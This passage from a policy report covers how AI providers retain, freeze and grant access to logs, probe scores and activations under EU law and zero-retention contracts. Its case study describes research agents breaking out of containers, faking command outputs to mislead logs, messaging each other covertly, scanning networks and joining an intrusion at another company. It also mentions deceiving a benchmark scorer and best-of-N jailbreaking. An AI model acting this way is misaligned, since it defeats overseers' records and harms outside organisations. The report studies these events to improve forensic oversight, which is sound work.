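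The company with the logging duty often has no activations to keep. If a recruitment firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system, but the activations exist only on the model supplier's chips. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, and they could use that agreement to settle whether the supplier records activations and how long it keeps them.

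### The GDPR's upper limit

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purposes for processing it require. The article doesn't set a specific period, so the controller has to choose one, tell users what it is or how it is determined, and be able to justify the choice.

A provider can use its own case files to set the retention period, by counting the days in each past investigation between the exchange in question and the investigator's first request for the records. If 95% of the requests came within 21 days, the provider can easily justify keeping records for 30 days, but not for two years. A provider with no past investigations has to guess, and should start with a short period, because it can easily extend the period for new records but can't undo unnecessary storage.

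The AI Act and the GDPR are compatible for the logs of a high-risk system. For the first six months, the AI Act gives the provider a reason to keep the logs. After that, the provider needs another reason. For everything else, including ordinary chatbot traffic and probably all raw activations, EU law limits how long data may be kept but sets no minimum.

### What providers publish

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. These logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Since a probe is a classifier, the same limit would seem to cover any stored probe scores. OpenAI may keep logs for longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. The second exception has no stated end date, so it is a poor model for a policy that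 must satisfy the GDPR.

The limit is much shorter for the key-value cache, which OpenAI may store in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Developers who use its newer models can set a minimum lifetime for the cache, but this doesn't change the maximum. The 24-hour limit is the closest published rule to one on activations, although a period chosen for caching may have no relation to how long an investigator would need the data.

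Other companies have chosen very different periods. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations that its classifiers had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Seven years is hard to reconcile with the view that a self-harm score beside an account name is a health record. Anthropic has also introduced a 30-day rule for its strongest models, which mainly affects customers with zero-retention contracts. Google logged prompts to its Gemini developer service for 55 days to detect abuse. Both companies revise these policies, so a drafter should check the current versions.

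A company that deploys a high-risk system can't rely on its supplier's default 30-day log to meet the six-month minimum. It has to export its own logs or negotiate a longer period.

### A worked schedule

If a provider records data at a steady rate $r$ and deletes each record after a time $T$, the store levels off at

$$V=r\,T$$

The example provider records 16.4 TB of activations a day for one layer, so keeping them for 30 days would take about 490 TB of storage. The schedule below avoids most of that. The 24-hour period follows OpenAI's practice, the 30-day period for text follows OpenAI's default, and the six-month period comes from the AI Act. The other periods are proposals.

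| Record | Period | Reason | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's running totals | End of session | Live scoring | Memory is empty after the session |
| Key-value cache | 24 hours | Speed | Age of the oldest entry |
| Token IDs and probe scores | 30 days; six months for high-risk logs | Review, replay, AI Act | Search for planted conversations |
| One layer, one token in 10,000 | 7 days | Measuring replay error | Age of the oldest entry |
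| One layer, flagged exchanges | Until review, at most 14 days | Checking the alarm | Compare with the list of open reviews |
| Features and descriptions | Same deletion date as the source text | They can reveal as much as the text | Search by conversation ID |
| Confirmed misuse | Until the case closes | Investigation | Case owner must renew every 90 days |
| Runnable copy of the model | As long as the longest log meant for replay | Replay | Trial replay before deletion, inventory after |
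| Deletion log without content | Two years | Proving that deletion happened | Yearly purge |

If the provider keeps the key-value cache for a tenth of its traffic, the first five records together take up about 34 TB, and all but 1 TB of that is the cache. A real provider's total would depend on its traffic and model, but the cache will usually account for most of it. A provider that wants to shrink its activation store should therefore look first at the caching system, which its safety team probably doesn't manage.

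Planted conversations are a better test of deletion than checking the age of the oldest entry, which works only for the databases that somebody remembers to check. Each day, testers send a few invented conversations through the live service, including some that set off a probe. The day after the records should have expired, they search for the invented names everywhere the data could have ended up: the main store, the feature database, the analytics system and engineers' working folders. This search can find copies that engineers made by hand, which a deletion program can miss even when it runs correctly.

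### Backups

Backups extend every retention period in the schedule. If the live store deletes a record after $T$ days and the backup system holds it for another $B$ days, a copy remains for $T+B$ days. With 30 days of one-layer activations and a 35-day backup cycle, the provider would hold 490 TB in the live store and about 1,065 TB in backups. It could not truthfully promise users deletion in less than 65 days.

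Ordinary activations don't need a backup. If a disk fails, the provider can regenerate them by replaying the saved text, or do without them. For records that do need a backup, the provider can encrypt each day's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes. NIST, the US standards institute, recognises this method, known as cryptographic erasure, in its guidance on disposing of storage media. The method fails if the key is also in a backup or if somebody has saved a decrypted copy of the data.

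Daily keys also make it easier to preserve records selectively. When an investigator needs a conversation from March 4, the system can decrypt it, encrypt it again with a key specific to the case, and still destroy the March 4 key on schedule, so everyone else's data from that day expires.

### When an alarm extends the period

A policy of keeping flagged exchanges for longer sounds narrow, but most of the people it affects may have done nothing wrong. The share of alarms that are correct is

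$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful sessions that the probe catches, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Alfano and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 94% of those. It would raise 94 correct alarms and about 5,600 false ones a day, so fewer than 2% would be correct. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, the figure would still be only 14%.

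The 0.56% rate comes from 18 false alarms in 3,217 sessions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.3% and 0.9%, and it could differ a lot on other kinds of work. If false alarms occurred at random at the 0.56% rate, a user with ten sessions a day would have an 81% chance of at least one in a month. Security engineers would probably get far more of them than other users, because their ordinary work resembles an attack, and a policy that extended retention for the whole account would keep nearly everything they wrote.

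An alarm should therefore extend the retention period only for the exchange that caused it. A second classifier can clear most false alarms within hours, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, and people can review the rest. (If one person can review 100 alarms a day, reviewing all 5,700 would take 57 people.) When a reviewer clears an exchange, the system should delete its activations immediately and return the text to its original deletion date. If nobody has reviewed the exchange after 14 days, the system should still delete the activations, because a backlog of alarms would otherwise keep them in storage indefinitely.

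A slow reviewer could cause the loss of real evidence, but the loss would be small under this schedule because the text and scores remain until day 30 and the provider can replay the text. The rule is harder to defend for a model with vector memory or latent reasoning, so that model's saved vectors should have the same deletion date as the text.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, a practice that the internet guideline RFC 3227 set out in 2002. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it to AI systems, from the most to the least volatile:

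1. chip memory, with activations and the key-value cache
2. the full text that the model had in front of it, including instructions and search results
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the ordinary memory of the machine that serves the model
5. serving logs
6. the document stores that the model can search
7. agents' saved memory and records of their actions
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and its history

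They call recovery from chip memory "largely aspirational" unless someone set up the recording before the incident. They add that the organisation first affected by an incident often cannot get the evidence most likely to explain it, because the provider holds the weights and the training data. Nobody has yet tested their proposed order on a body of real investigations.

The ranking orders evidence by how quickly it disappears, not by how much it is worth. Replaying the text (the second item) through the weights (the eighth) can recover activations, but unsaved text can't be recovered. During a live attack, a responder shouldn't delay the shutdown to copy a key-value cache (about 65 GB for a session of 200,000 tokens in the example model) if the text and the weights are safe. The ranking may also overstate how long weights will remain available. They survive well on a disk, but a provider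 can withdraw a model or restrict access to it within days of an incident.

### Starting and ending a freeze

A freeze suspends deletion of a defined set of records, chosen according to what could have caused the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into system factors such as training data and instructions, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. It matches these causes to the records investigators would need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Freezing conversations alone may not be enough. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected that several training changes had interacted to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. Stored activations might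 show the flattery but not those training changes.

When records are frozen can matter more than how long they are normally kept, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows. OpenAI's technical report says its agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service for software packages. The first message dates from May 12. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face 69 days later, on July 20, but it had earlier signs that something was wrong. The table shows how far back the records would have gone if OpenAI had deleted records after 30 days and frozen the remaining ones at each of these points.

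| Date of freeze | What OpenAI had noticed | Oldest record left |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet | April 26 |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | May 28 |
| July 5 | An administrator-level break-in to Artifactory | June 5 |
| July 20 | A link to the Hugging Face intrusion | June 20 |

Only the earliest freeze would have saved the first message. The example is hypothetical, because these were research runs, not customer traffic, and OpenAI evidently kept records for longer, since its timeline goes back to a file that an agent wrote on April 20. But with a 30-day retention period, the later investigation could not have seen how the agents' habit began. Preserved records also achieve little until somebody studies them. OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage on July 5, but it reports that the leaders responsible for incident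 response did not yet grasp the significance of the messages, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

A provider should therefore allow a freeze on suspicion of an incident, and keep its storage needs low. Pausing the deletion of text and scores for a week would add 168 GB to the example provider's storage. During that week, nobody should read the records except to decide which ones to keep. The order should include the model, the dates, the types of record, who made the decision and when the freeze lapses. A fixed end date is needed because even a short freeze on a consumer service affects millions of people with no connection to the incident. If the team can't narrow the scope within the week, it should have to justify an extension in writing. A freeze can't lapse while a court or the EU's AI Office requires the records.

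The first selection of records to freeze should be based on system and time, because keyword searches find only what investigators already know to look for. OpenAI initially gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, it searched for every agent that had touched the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

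For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act also restricts how a provider investigates a serious incident. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It has to notify the authorities but doesn't need their permission. How this applies to an urgent repair is less clear, because the same article requires corrective action. The restriction covers the system and doesn't mention logs, so a provider could argue that routine deletion remains lawful. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because a regulator who finds that the relevant logs expired a week after the incident will ask why nobody stopped the deletion. The article will have practical effect once the high-risk rules apply.

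### Proving that nobody changed the records

Once records are frozen, investigators need to show that nobody has altered them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend the usual forensic methods: hash each item on collection, store it where nobody can overwrite it, and log every transfer. A provider can also link the hashes into a chain. For each record $x_i$, the software computes

$$c_i=\mathrm{hash}\big(c_{i-1}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{hash}(x_i)\big)$$

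where $\Vert$ joins two strings. Changing one record changes its link and every later one. If the provider sends the newest link to an outside party each evening (usually just 32 bytes), it can't later rewrite that day's log without detection. It can still delete a record at a user's request, because it can keep the record's hash and verify the rest of the chain. The hashes should cover the encrypted records, so that nobody can use them to test guesses about the text. A digital signature adds proof of which system or person created the entry.

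Investigators can use hashes to check activations stored after an incident, because they only need to confirm that the file hasn't changed, not that a replay matches it.

The custody record should list everyone who copied or opened the evidence, with the time, the reason and the tools they used. For activations, it should also give the model version, the layer, the numerical precision, and whether the numbers came from the live session or a replay. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a stronger guarantee they call model version attestation, which is a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the provider updates the model before a regulator investigates. Without attestation, the regulator can't show that the model it examines is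 the one that did the harm.

Retaining or freezing a record does not help if it was false from the start. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR report on the OpenAI incident, describes how agents learned to falsify records of their own commands. The agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the software that ran their commands. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of such tests in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

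A hash taken afterwards would have certified the false output as authentic. Protection has to start earlier, with a log that the agent can't reach and a second, independent log to compare it with. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the host machine's log shows something else, the mismatch is itself evidence.

The records also had gaps unrelated to deception. Most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because containers had reset and wiped recent entries. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 commands. To test how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any provider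 could run the same check on a frozen set of records.

### What stored activations or usable weights would have added

The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut that model down and locked its weights in restricted storage by the time the investigators arrived on July 29, so they couldn't query it.

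Stored activations would not have exposed the falsified commands. The agents' technique changed what a command did and what it returned, but the agents saw only the output that appears in the transcript. Activations would have recorded how the model processed the word "SPOOFTEST", but not which command the machine actually ran. The falsified passages would not have prevented an accurate replay, because a replay needs only the text that the model read.

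Logging the text on the server that runs the model, out of the agents' reach, is the remedy for the missing stretches. These gaps are a better argument for storing activations, because if a container reset erased an hour of an agent's work, activations saved outside the container would preserve some trace of it. But the tokens would too, and they are far easier to keep and read.

Activations might have helped most in understanding the agents' motives, which Wijk and colleagues could judge only from what the agents had written. The agents wrote openly about deceiving their benchmark's automated scorer, but only rarely and weakly about evading human notice. A probe trained to detect concern about human oversight might have shown whether the model also represented the topic when the agents didn't write about it. The probe could equally have misled researchers, since it can pick up mentions of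 oversight even when the agents have no intent to escape it. Nobody has published such a probe for this model, and without usable weights, researchers could have trained one only on stored activations from the incident.

A probe could also have provided a check on the investigators' main tool, because a linear classifier can make mistakes but cannot plan to mislead anyone. The transcripts were too long for people to read, often many millions of tokens each, so the team relied on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Its summaries sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators had no specific evidence that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

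The amount of storage those activations need depends on when recording starts. If each of the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens and the model had the same dimensions as the example model, activations from one layer would take about 106 TB, compared with 26 GB for the text. That is a manageable amount to store for a major incident. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody knew in advance which ones would matter. Recording one layer for 30,000 agents with transcripts of the same average length would have taken 2,500 TB for one set of evaluations.

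Usable weights would probably have been more useful than any quantity of stored activations, because they would have allowed experiments. The investigators could have removed a single message from an agent's context, such as another agent's plea for help, and counted how often the agent still joined the attack. They could also have replaced an impossible task with a solvable one. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, similarly complained that the team apparently could not run such tests. OpenAI's follow-up work suggests how useful they can be. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the agents ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product.

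OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away. The model had just helped break into another company, and a thief could steal any runnable copy, or a careless employee could connect one to a network. But if nobody may run the preserved weights, nobody can examine the evidence. A compromise, proposed here, is to keep one runnable copy on isolated machines with simulated tools, for use only in the investigation.

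If even that is too dangerous, the provider can instead use the replay proposed for withdrawn models and save one layer's activations before it locks the weights. OpenAI identified the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and stopped all use of the model on July 25. At an assumed 10,000 tokens a second per server, ten servers could have replayed 6.5 billion tokens in about 18 hours. The replay would have been accurate only if OpenAI also had a record of each agent's context at each step, because software for long-running agents often summarises or drops earlier text.

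## Deciding who holds the data when customers are promised zero retention

A retention schedule has little to cover when the provider keeps almost no records, as its contracts with many banks, hospitals and law firms require. The usual arrangement is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that they couldn't police their strongest models by checking one request at a time, so they and their customers had to decide who would keep the conversations.

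### What the promise leaves out

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention in broad terms. The company doesn't keep prompts or responses, its staff can't review customers' content, and it doesn't train on that content unless the customer opts in.

OpenAI's developer documentation is worded more narrowly. Under ZDR, OpenAI excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs, but in the documentation it counts classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI keep a misuse score for a hospital's request without breaching the contract. Anthropic states openly that it still retains its safety classifiers' results under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. It may also store inputs and outputs where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

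Other records remain because a feature requires them. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs even for ZDR customers who use those features, and it may hold the encrypted key-value cache for up to 24 hours. If its software detects possible child sexual abuse in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every plan.

Neither company's wording mentions activations. A provider could argue that activations are by-products of its own model, and so are neither inputs nor outputs. The customer could answer that anyone with the model's weights can often reconstruct the prompt from the activations, so keeping them amounts to keeping the prompt. The experimental evidence favors the customer, but a customer such as a hospital shouldn't have to go to court to settle the question. A clearer contract, proposed here, would commit the provider to keeping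 no prompts, responses or anything computed from them, apart from listed exceptions such as misuse scores or the cache. For each exception, the contract would state the purpose, how long the data is kept and who may read it.

The same gap affects where data may be sent. OpenAI lets customers choose a region for storing their content, but the choice doesn't cover "system data", which includes metadata that does not contain customer content. It is unclear whether a score, which is derived from content, also contains it, and the answer determines whether a European hospital's scores may leave Europe.

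OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for a specific model, with written notice, and substitute Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, it stores content in encrypted logs that no human reads unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read any content the classifiers flag.

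### From the 30-day rule to the public beta

The dispute began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and ended zero data retention (ZDR) for customers using them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the six models now under the rule: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers' existing terms still apply to every other Claude model.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains conversations because some attacks can look harmless until someone views many requests together. These include espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through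 a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access.

Anthropic's two pages differ on how long it keeps the data. One gives 30 days and the other "at least 30 days". One lets Anthropic keep conversations longer if they are under safety investigation, and the other if its automated systems have flagged them. Most flags may be false alarms, so the exception for flagged conversations could cover far more people, and a drafter who borrows from this policy should use the investigation exception instead.

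Customers objected quickly. *Zero, with an asterisk*, an article on an anonymous website, reports that the day after the launch Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, although Microsoft resells the model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also names Microsoft among the companies that reacted. Another concern was where the data would be held. Amazon's launch announcement, as quoted on Hacker Neus, a mirror of a discussion forum, warned that retained data would leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic's current page says that the data stays inside that boundary.

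Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections in more detail. A company that adds a new holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A promise that Anthropic's reviewers would rarely look at such material didn't solve that problem, because the reviewers weren't cleared to see it at all.

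OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with the 30-day rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, alongside Fable 5.1. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. Anthropic's system entered public beta on November 24, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

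The 30-day rule remains the default. Until the new system is ready for them, eligible organisations may use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

### Why detection needs a memory

Both companies make the same technical claim, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that each request from a careful attacker is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. After $n$ requests, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are

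$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{attacker})}{P(x_i\mid\text{ordinary user})}$$

where $x_i$ is the content of request $i$. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a single request raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is useless. Thirty such requests multiply the odds by about 190,000 and raise it to 95%. An attacker who sent one a week would have only four in a 30-day window, and the probability would stay near 0.05%.

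These figures are invented, and the formula treats the requests as independent, which they rarely are. A professional security tester might send thirty similar requests for one innocent reason, so a real system's estimate should be less certain than this one.

The provider could also use the formula to keep much less data, by storing one running total per account, updating it after each request and discarding the text. This would catch an attacker whose requests all look slightly suspicious, but it would miss a question about one company's mail server followed by a draft email to that company's staff, because only the content links the two. It also couldn't find a pattern that nobody had thought to score.

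Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that the companies differ over how much original content they need besides the signals. Neither company's announcement gives detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much storing text improves detection over storing scores alone.

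*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack of this kind, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent targeted about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### How Private Safety Processing works

A customer that wants zero data retention with Private Safety Processing first sets up storage on infrastructure it controls. Its prompts and responses stay there, and automated systems analyze related interactions together instead of one at a time. When they detect a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't see the content, even when an exchange is flagged. The customer investigates using its own records and can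 choose to share some of them if it wants to appeal.

An alert with 20 categories and five levels of severity would have 100 possible values, which fit in fewer than seven bits. A single activation from the example model takes 131,072 bits. Nobody could reconstruct a prompt from such an alert, but it's enough to accuse someone, and OpenAI's staff can't check whether the accusation is true.

Appeals are therefore the weak point. Suppose a law firm asks a model to analyse malicious software for a client's lawsuit, and OpenAI receives the alert "cyber misuse, high". To clear itself, the firm would have to hand over privileged documents, which it may have no right to do. As a partial solution, this report proposes that the firm and OpenAI agree in advance on an outside reviewer who may see such material and report only whether the alert was correct.

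OpenAI also announced a second option, in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its documentation now lists Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. This may not be the option it announced, because the entry for Private Retention doesn't mention customer keys and refers readers to an appendix of the technical white paper. The separate feature for customer keys applies to application state, which the documentation treats as a different category from abuse-monitoring logs. A customer moved to Private Retention should ask OpenAI in writing who can decrypt the logs.

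It should also ask which requests the logs include. According to the documentation, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, but the documentation doesn't give the sample's size. If it were 5%, the logs would include only one or two of the thirty faintly suspicious requests in the earlier example, too few to show the pattern.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's design has the same basic structure. Prompts and responses go to the customer's own cloud account, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after that, according to Pogorelec. The customer sets the access rules and encrypts the data with its own keys. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their instructions.

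When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can load into its usual alert system. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

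Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud are an exception, because the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has to assess how Amazon handles its conversations, even though Anthropic designed the model.

Anthropic announced in September that organisations could switch on customer-owned storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. If a supplier says only that it "uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards", buyers may not know who can read which data, so they should ask about each setting.

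In the announcement, Anthropic also doesn't say what its own enforcement staff receive, if anything, when flags go directly to the customer, or how a customer can contest a decision. OpenAI's account is clearer on both points. The difference matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model, because a flag sent only to that customer does nothing to stop the misuse.

Under both designs, "zero retention" now means zero retention by the provider. The Stack points out that Anthropic's customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, though under their own retention policies. A hospital that previously logged nothing could create a new store of patients' conversations by signing up to a ZDR product. It would then have to secure those records, set a date for deleting them, and answer patients' requests about them.

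### What holding the key achieves

A customer can hold the key and still let the provider's software use it. The review software has to read conversations to judge them, so they must be decrypted at some point. Under OpenAI's instructions for customer-managed keys, the customer creates a master key in its own cloud account and a role that OpenAI assumes to use the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key.

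The customer gets a record of each use of the keys and can stop further use by revoking permission, but can't control what the software does with text it has already decrypted. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys, which can be true even though the design requires its software to read everything.

Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data sealed during computation, can narrow this gap. Through remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. The customer's key service can then refuse to decrypt anything unless the fingerprint matches a version the customer or an auditor has inspected.

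In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, says these methods can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates involve a trade-off because any change to the program changes its fingerprint. If customers must approve each new version, a fix for an ongoing attack may be delayed by a week, but if the provider can release new versions without approval, customers must once again trust the provider.

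Customers should ask whether the key service checks the program's fingerprint, who inspects that program, and whether it can send out anything besides the alert. Without good answers, customer keys mostly protect against a thief who copies the stored data.

### Fitting activations into these designs

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their systems for prompts and responses, so what follows is analysis.

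A bank can record its own prompts and responses because both cross its network, but it can't record activations, which exist only on the chips that run the model. The chips belong to the provider or, on some platforms, to a cloud company. For the bank to hold the activations, whichever company owns the chips would have to export them.

The cost depends more on how often software reads the data than on storage. Suppose a customer processes 10 million tokens a day with the example model. Over a 30-day window, one layer of activations would take up 4.9 TB, compared with 1.2 GB for the token IDs. At an assumed price of $23 per terabyte per month, storing the activations would cost about $113 a month. But if the review software reread the whole window every day from another company's cloud, at an assumed $90 per terabyte transferred, the monthly transfer charge would be about $13,000 for activations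 and $3 for token IDs. Running the software inside the customer's own cloud would avoid most of the transfer charge.

The provider has its own reason to refuse, since activations can reveal how its model works. A customer that held both the text and the activations would have matching pairs in large numbers. One way round this is to encrypt each activation $h$ twice:

$$c=E_{\text{customer}}\big(E_{\text{provider}}(h)\big)$$

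Neither party can then read the record alone. The customer can make it permanently unreadable by destroying its key, and the provider can stop the customer from studying the model. But either party can also block an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

Replay usually avoids the need for anyone to store activations between incidents. The customer keeps the text and shares it only when an incident needs to be examined. The provider then runs it through the model on an isolated machine, reports the results of the agreed probes and deletes the activations. The probe scores are the only information about the model's internals that leaves the provider.

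An accurate replay also needs any text that the provider doesn't show to customers, such as its own instructions or the model's written reasoning. The provider could keep this hidden text in the customer's storage, encrypted so that only the provider's replay system can read it. The provider could also keep a keyed hash of the whole record to detect whether a customer changed a conversation before handing it over. The contract would need to list the hash as a separate exception.

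Live probes cause less difficulty because they need no stored activations, but their scores still need a rule. If a provider adds probe results to an alert, it should choose the labels from a fixed list and leave out any free-text description of the model's internal state. Such descriptions can quote the prompt, so a Safety Case that included one could reveal what the user wrote even if the prompt itself was left out.

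### Three custody designs compared

The analysis in the table below relies on the two companies' descriptions of their designs, because neither has published test results. "Provider custody" corresponds to Anthropic's 30-day rule, and the last column corresponds to the option OpenAI announced in August.

| | Provider custody | Customer custody | Provider storage under customer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
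| Misuse detection | Best across different customers | Good within one customer | Good within one customer; harder for the customer to delete evidence unnoticed |
| Privacy | Depends on the provider's access controls | Best against the provider's staff; adds a store at the customer | Good if only inspected software can use the key |
| Incident investigation | Fastest | Needs each customer's consent and surviving logs | Needs consent; records are in one place |
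| Cost | Mostly the provider's | Storage, reading and reviewers fall on the customer | Provider pays for storage; customer runs keys and reviews alerts |

The best holder of the data for detecting misuse depends on who the attacker is. If an employee misuses the company's account, the company's own security team knows that person's job and can judge the alert better than any provider. If a thief uses stolen credentials, the team can cancel them within minutes. But if the customer is a front company, letting the customer hold the data leaves the evidence with the suspect. Under OpenAI's design, the provider still has the category and severity, which may justify closing the account, but it can learn little from them about the victims.

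An attacker can also spread an attack across several customers' accounts. Suppose the thief in the earlier example had credentials from five companies and sent six requests through each. Software that reviewed each company's storage separately would estimate the probability of an attack at about 0.11%, compared with 95% if it reviewed all thirty requests together. The provider could combine running totals from different customers without moving any text, but it would first need a way to recognise that the five accounts are connected.

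A large incident would be hard to reconstruct if customers held the data. If a model started exceeding its instructions at 200 companies, the provider would have to ask each one for logs. Some would have deleted theirs on their own schedules, and those with the most embarrassing failures would have the most reason to refuse. A sensible contract would therefore set a minimum retention period, such as the length of the monitoring window, and require the customer to freeze certain records when the provider gives notice. It would also specify which records the customer must share after a serious incident. These terms are proposals, but without them the provider can't freeze records that customers hold.

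The work of checking alerts moves as well. In Gogia's view, zero retention shifts the forensic burden rather than removing it. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, though cloud companies bill customers for storage, reading and transfers. Staff time could easily cost more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.56% of sessions, the rate that Reflection AI's probe reached on ordinary coding work, a company with 2,000 sessions a day would have about 11 false alarms to review daily. Wells Fargo has staff to do that, but a medical practice with six employees doesn't, so its alerts could go unread and protect no one.

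Letting customers hold the text suits large regulated organisations with their own security staff, as long as the provider receives enough of a signal to act against a malicious customer. Smaller businesses are probably better served if the provider stores the text encrypted under the customer's own keys and they can call on an outside reviewer. For activations, the best default under any zero-retention contract is to store none and rely on replay. If replay is impossible because the model is about to become unavailable or keeps its memory as vectors, the provider should hold the doubly encrypted records for flagged exchanges only, after telling the customer in writing.

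## Granting access to staff and outside evaluators

Stored activations are useful only if someone is allowed to read them, but anyone who reads them can learn more about users and the model than the job requires. Courts and regulators can demand access without the company's consent, but the company can set terms for everyone else because they need its permission.

### Who may read what

No known law or standard governs who may read activations, so the table below is a proposal. Each group would get the least revealing form of data that still lets it do its job.

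| Reader | Purpose | Form of data | Approval | Time limit | Record of each query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call safety staff | Deciding on a live alert | Score and flagged text; stored description if doubt remains | Automatic for the flagged exchange; a second person for anything more | 24 hours per alert | Alert number, records opened, decision |
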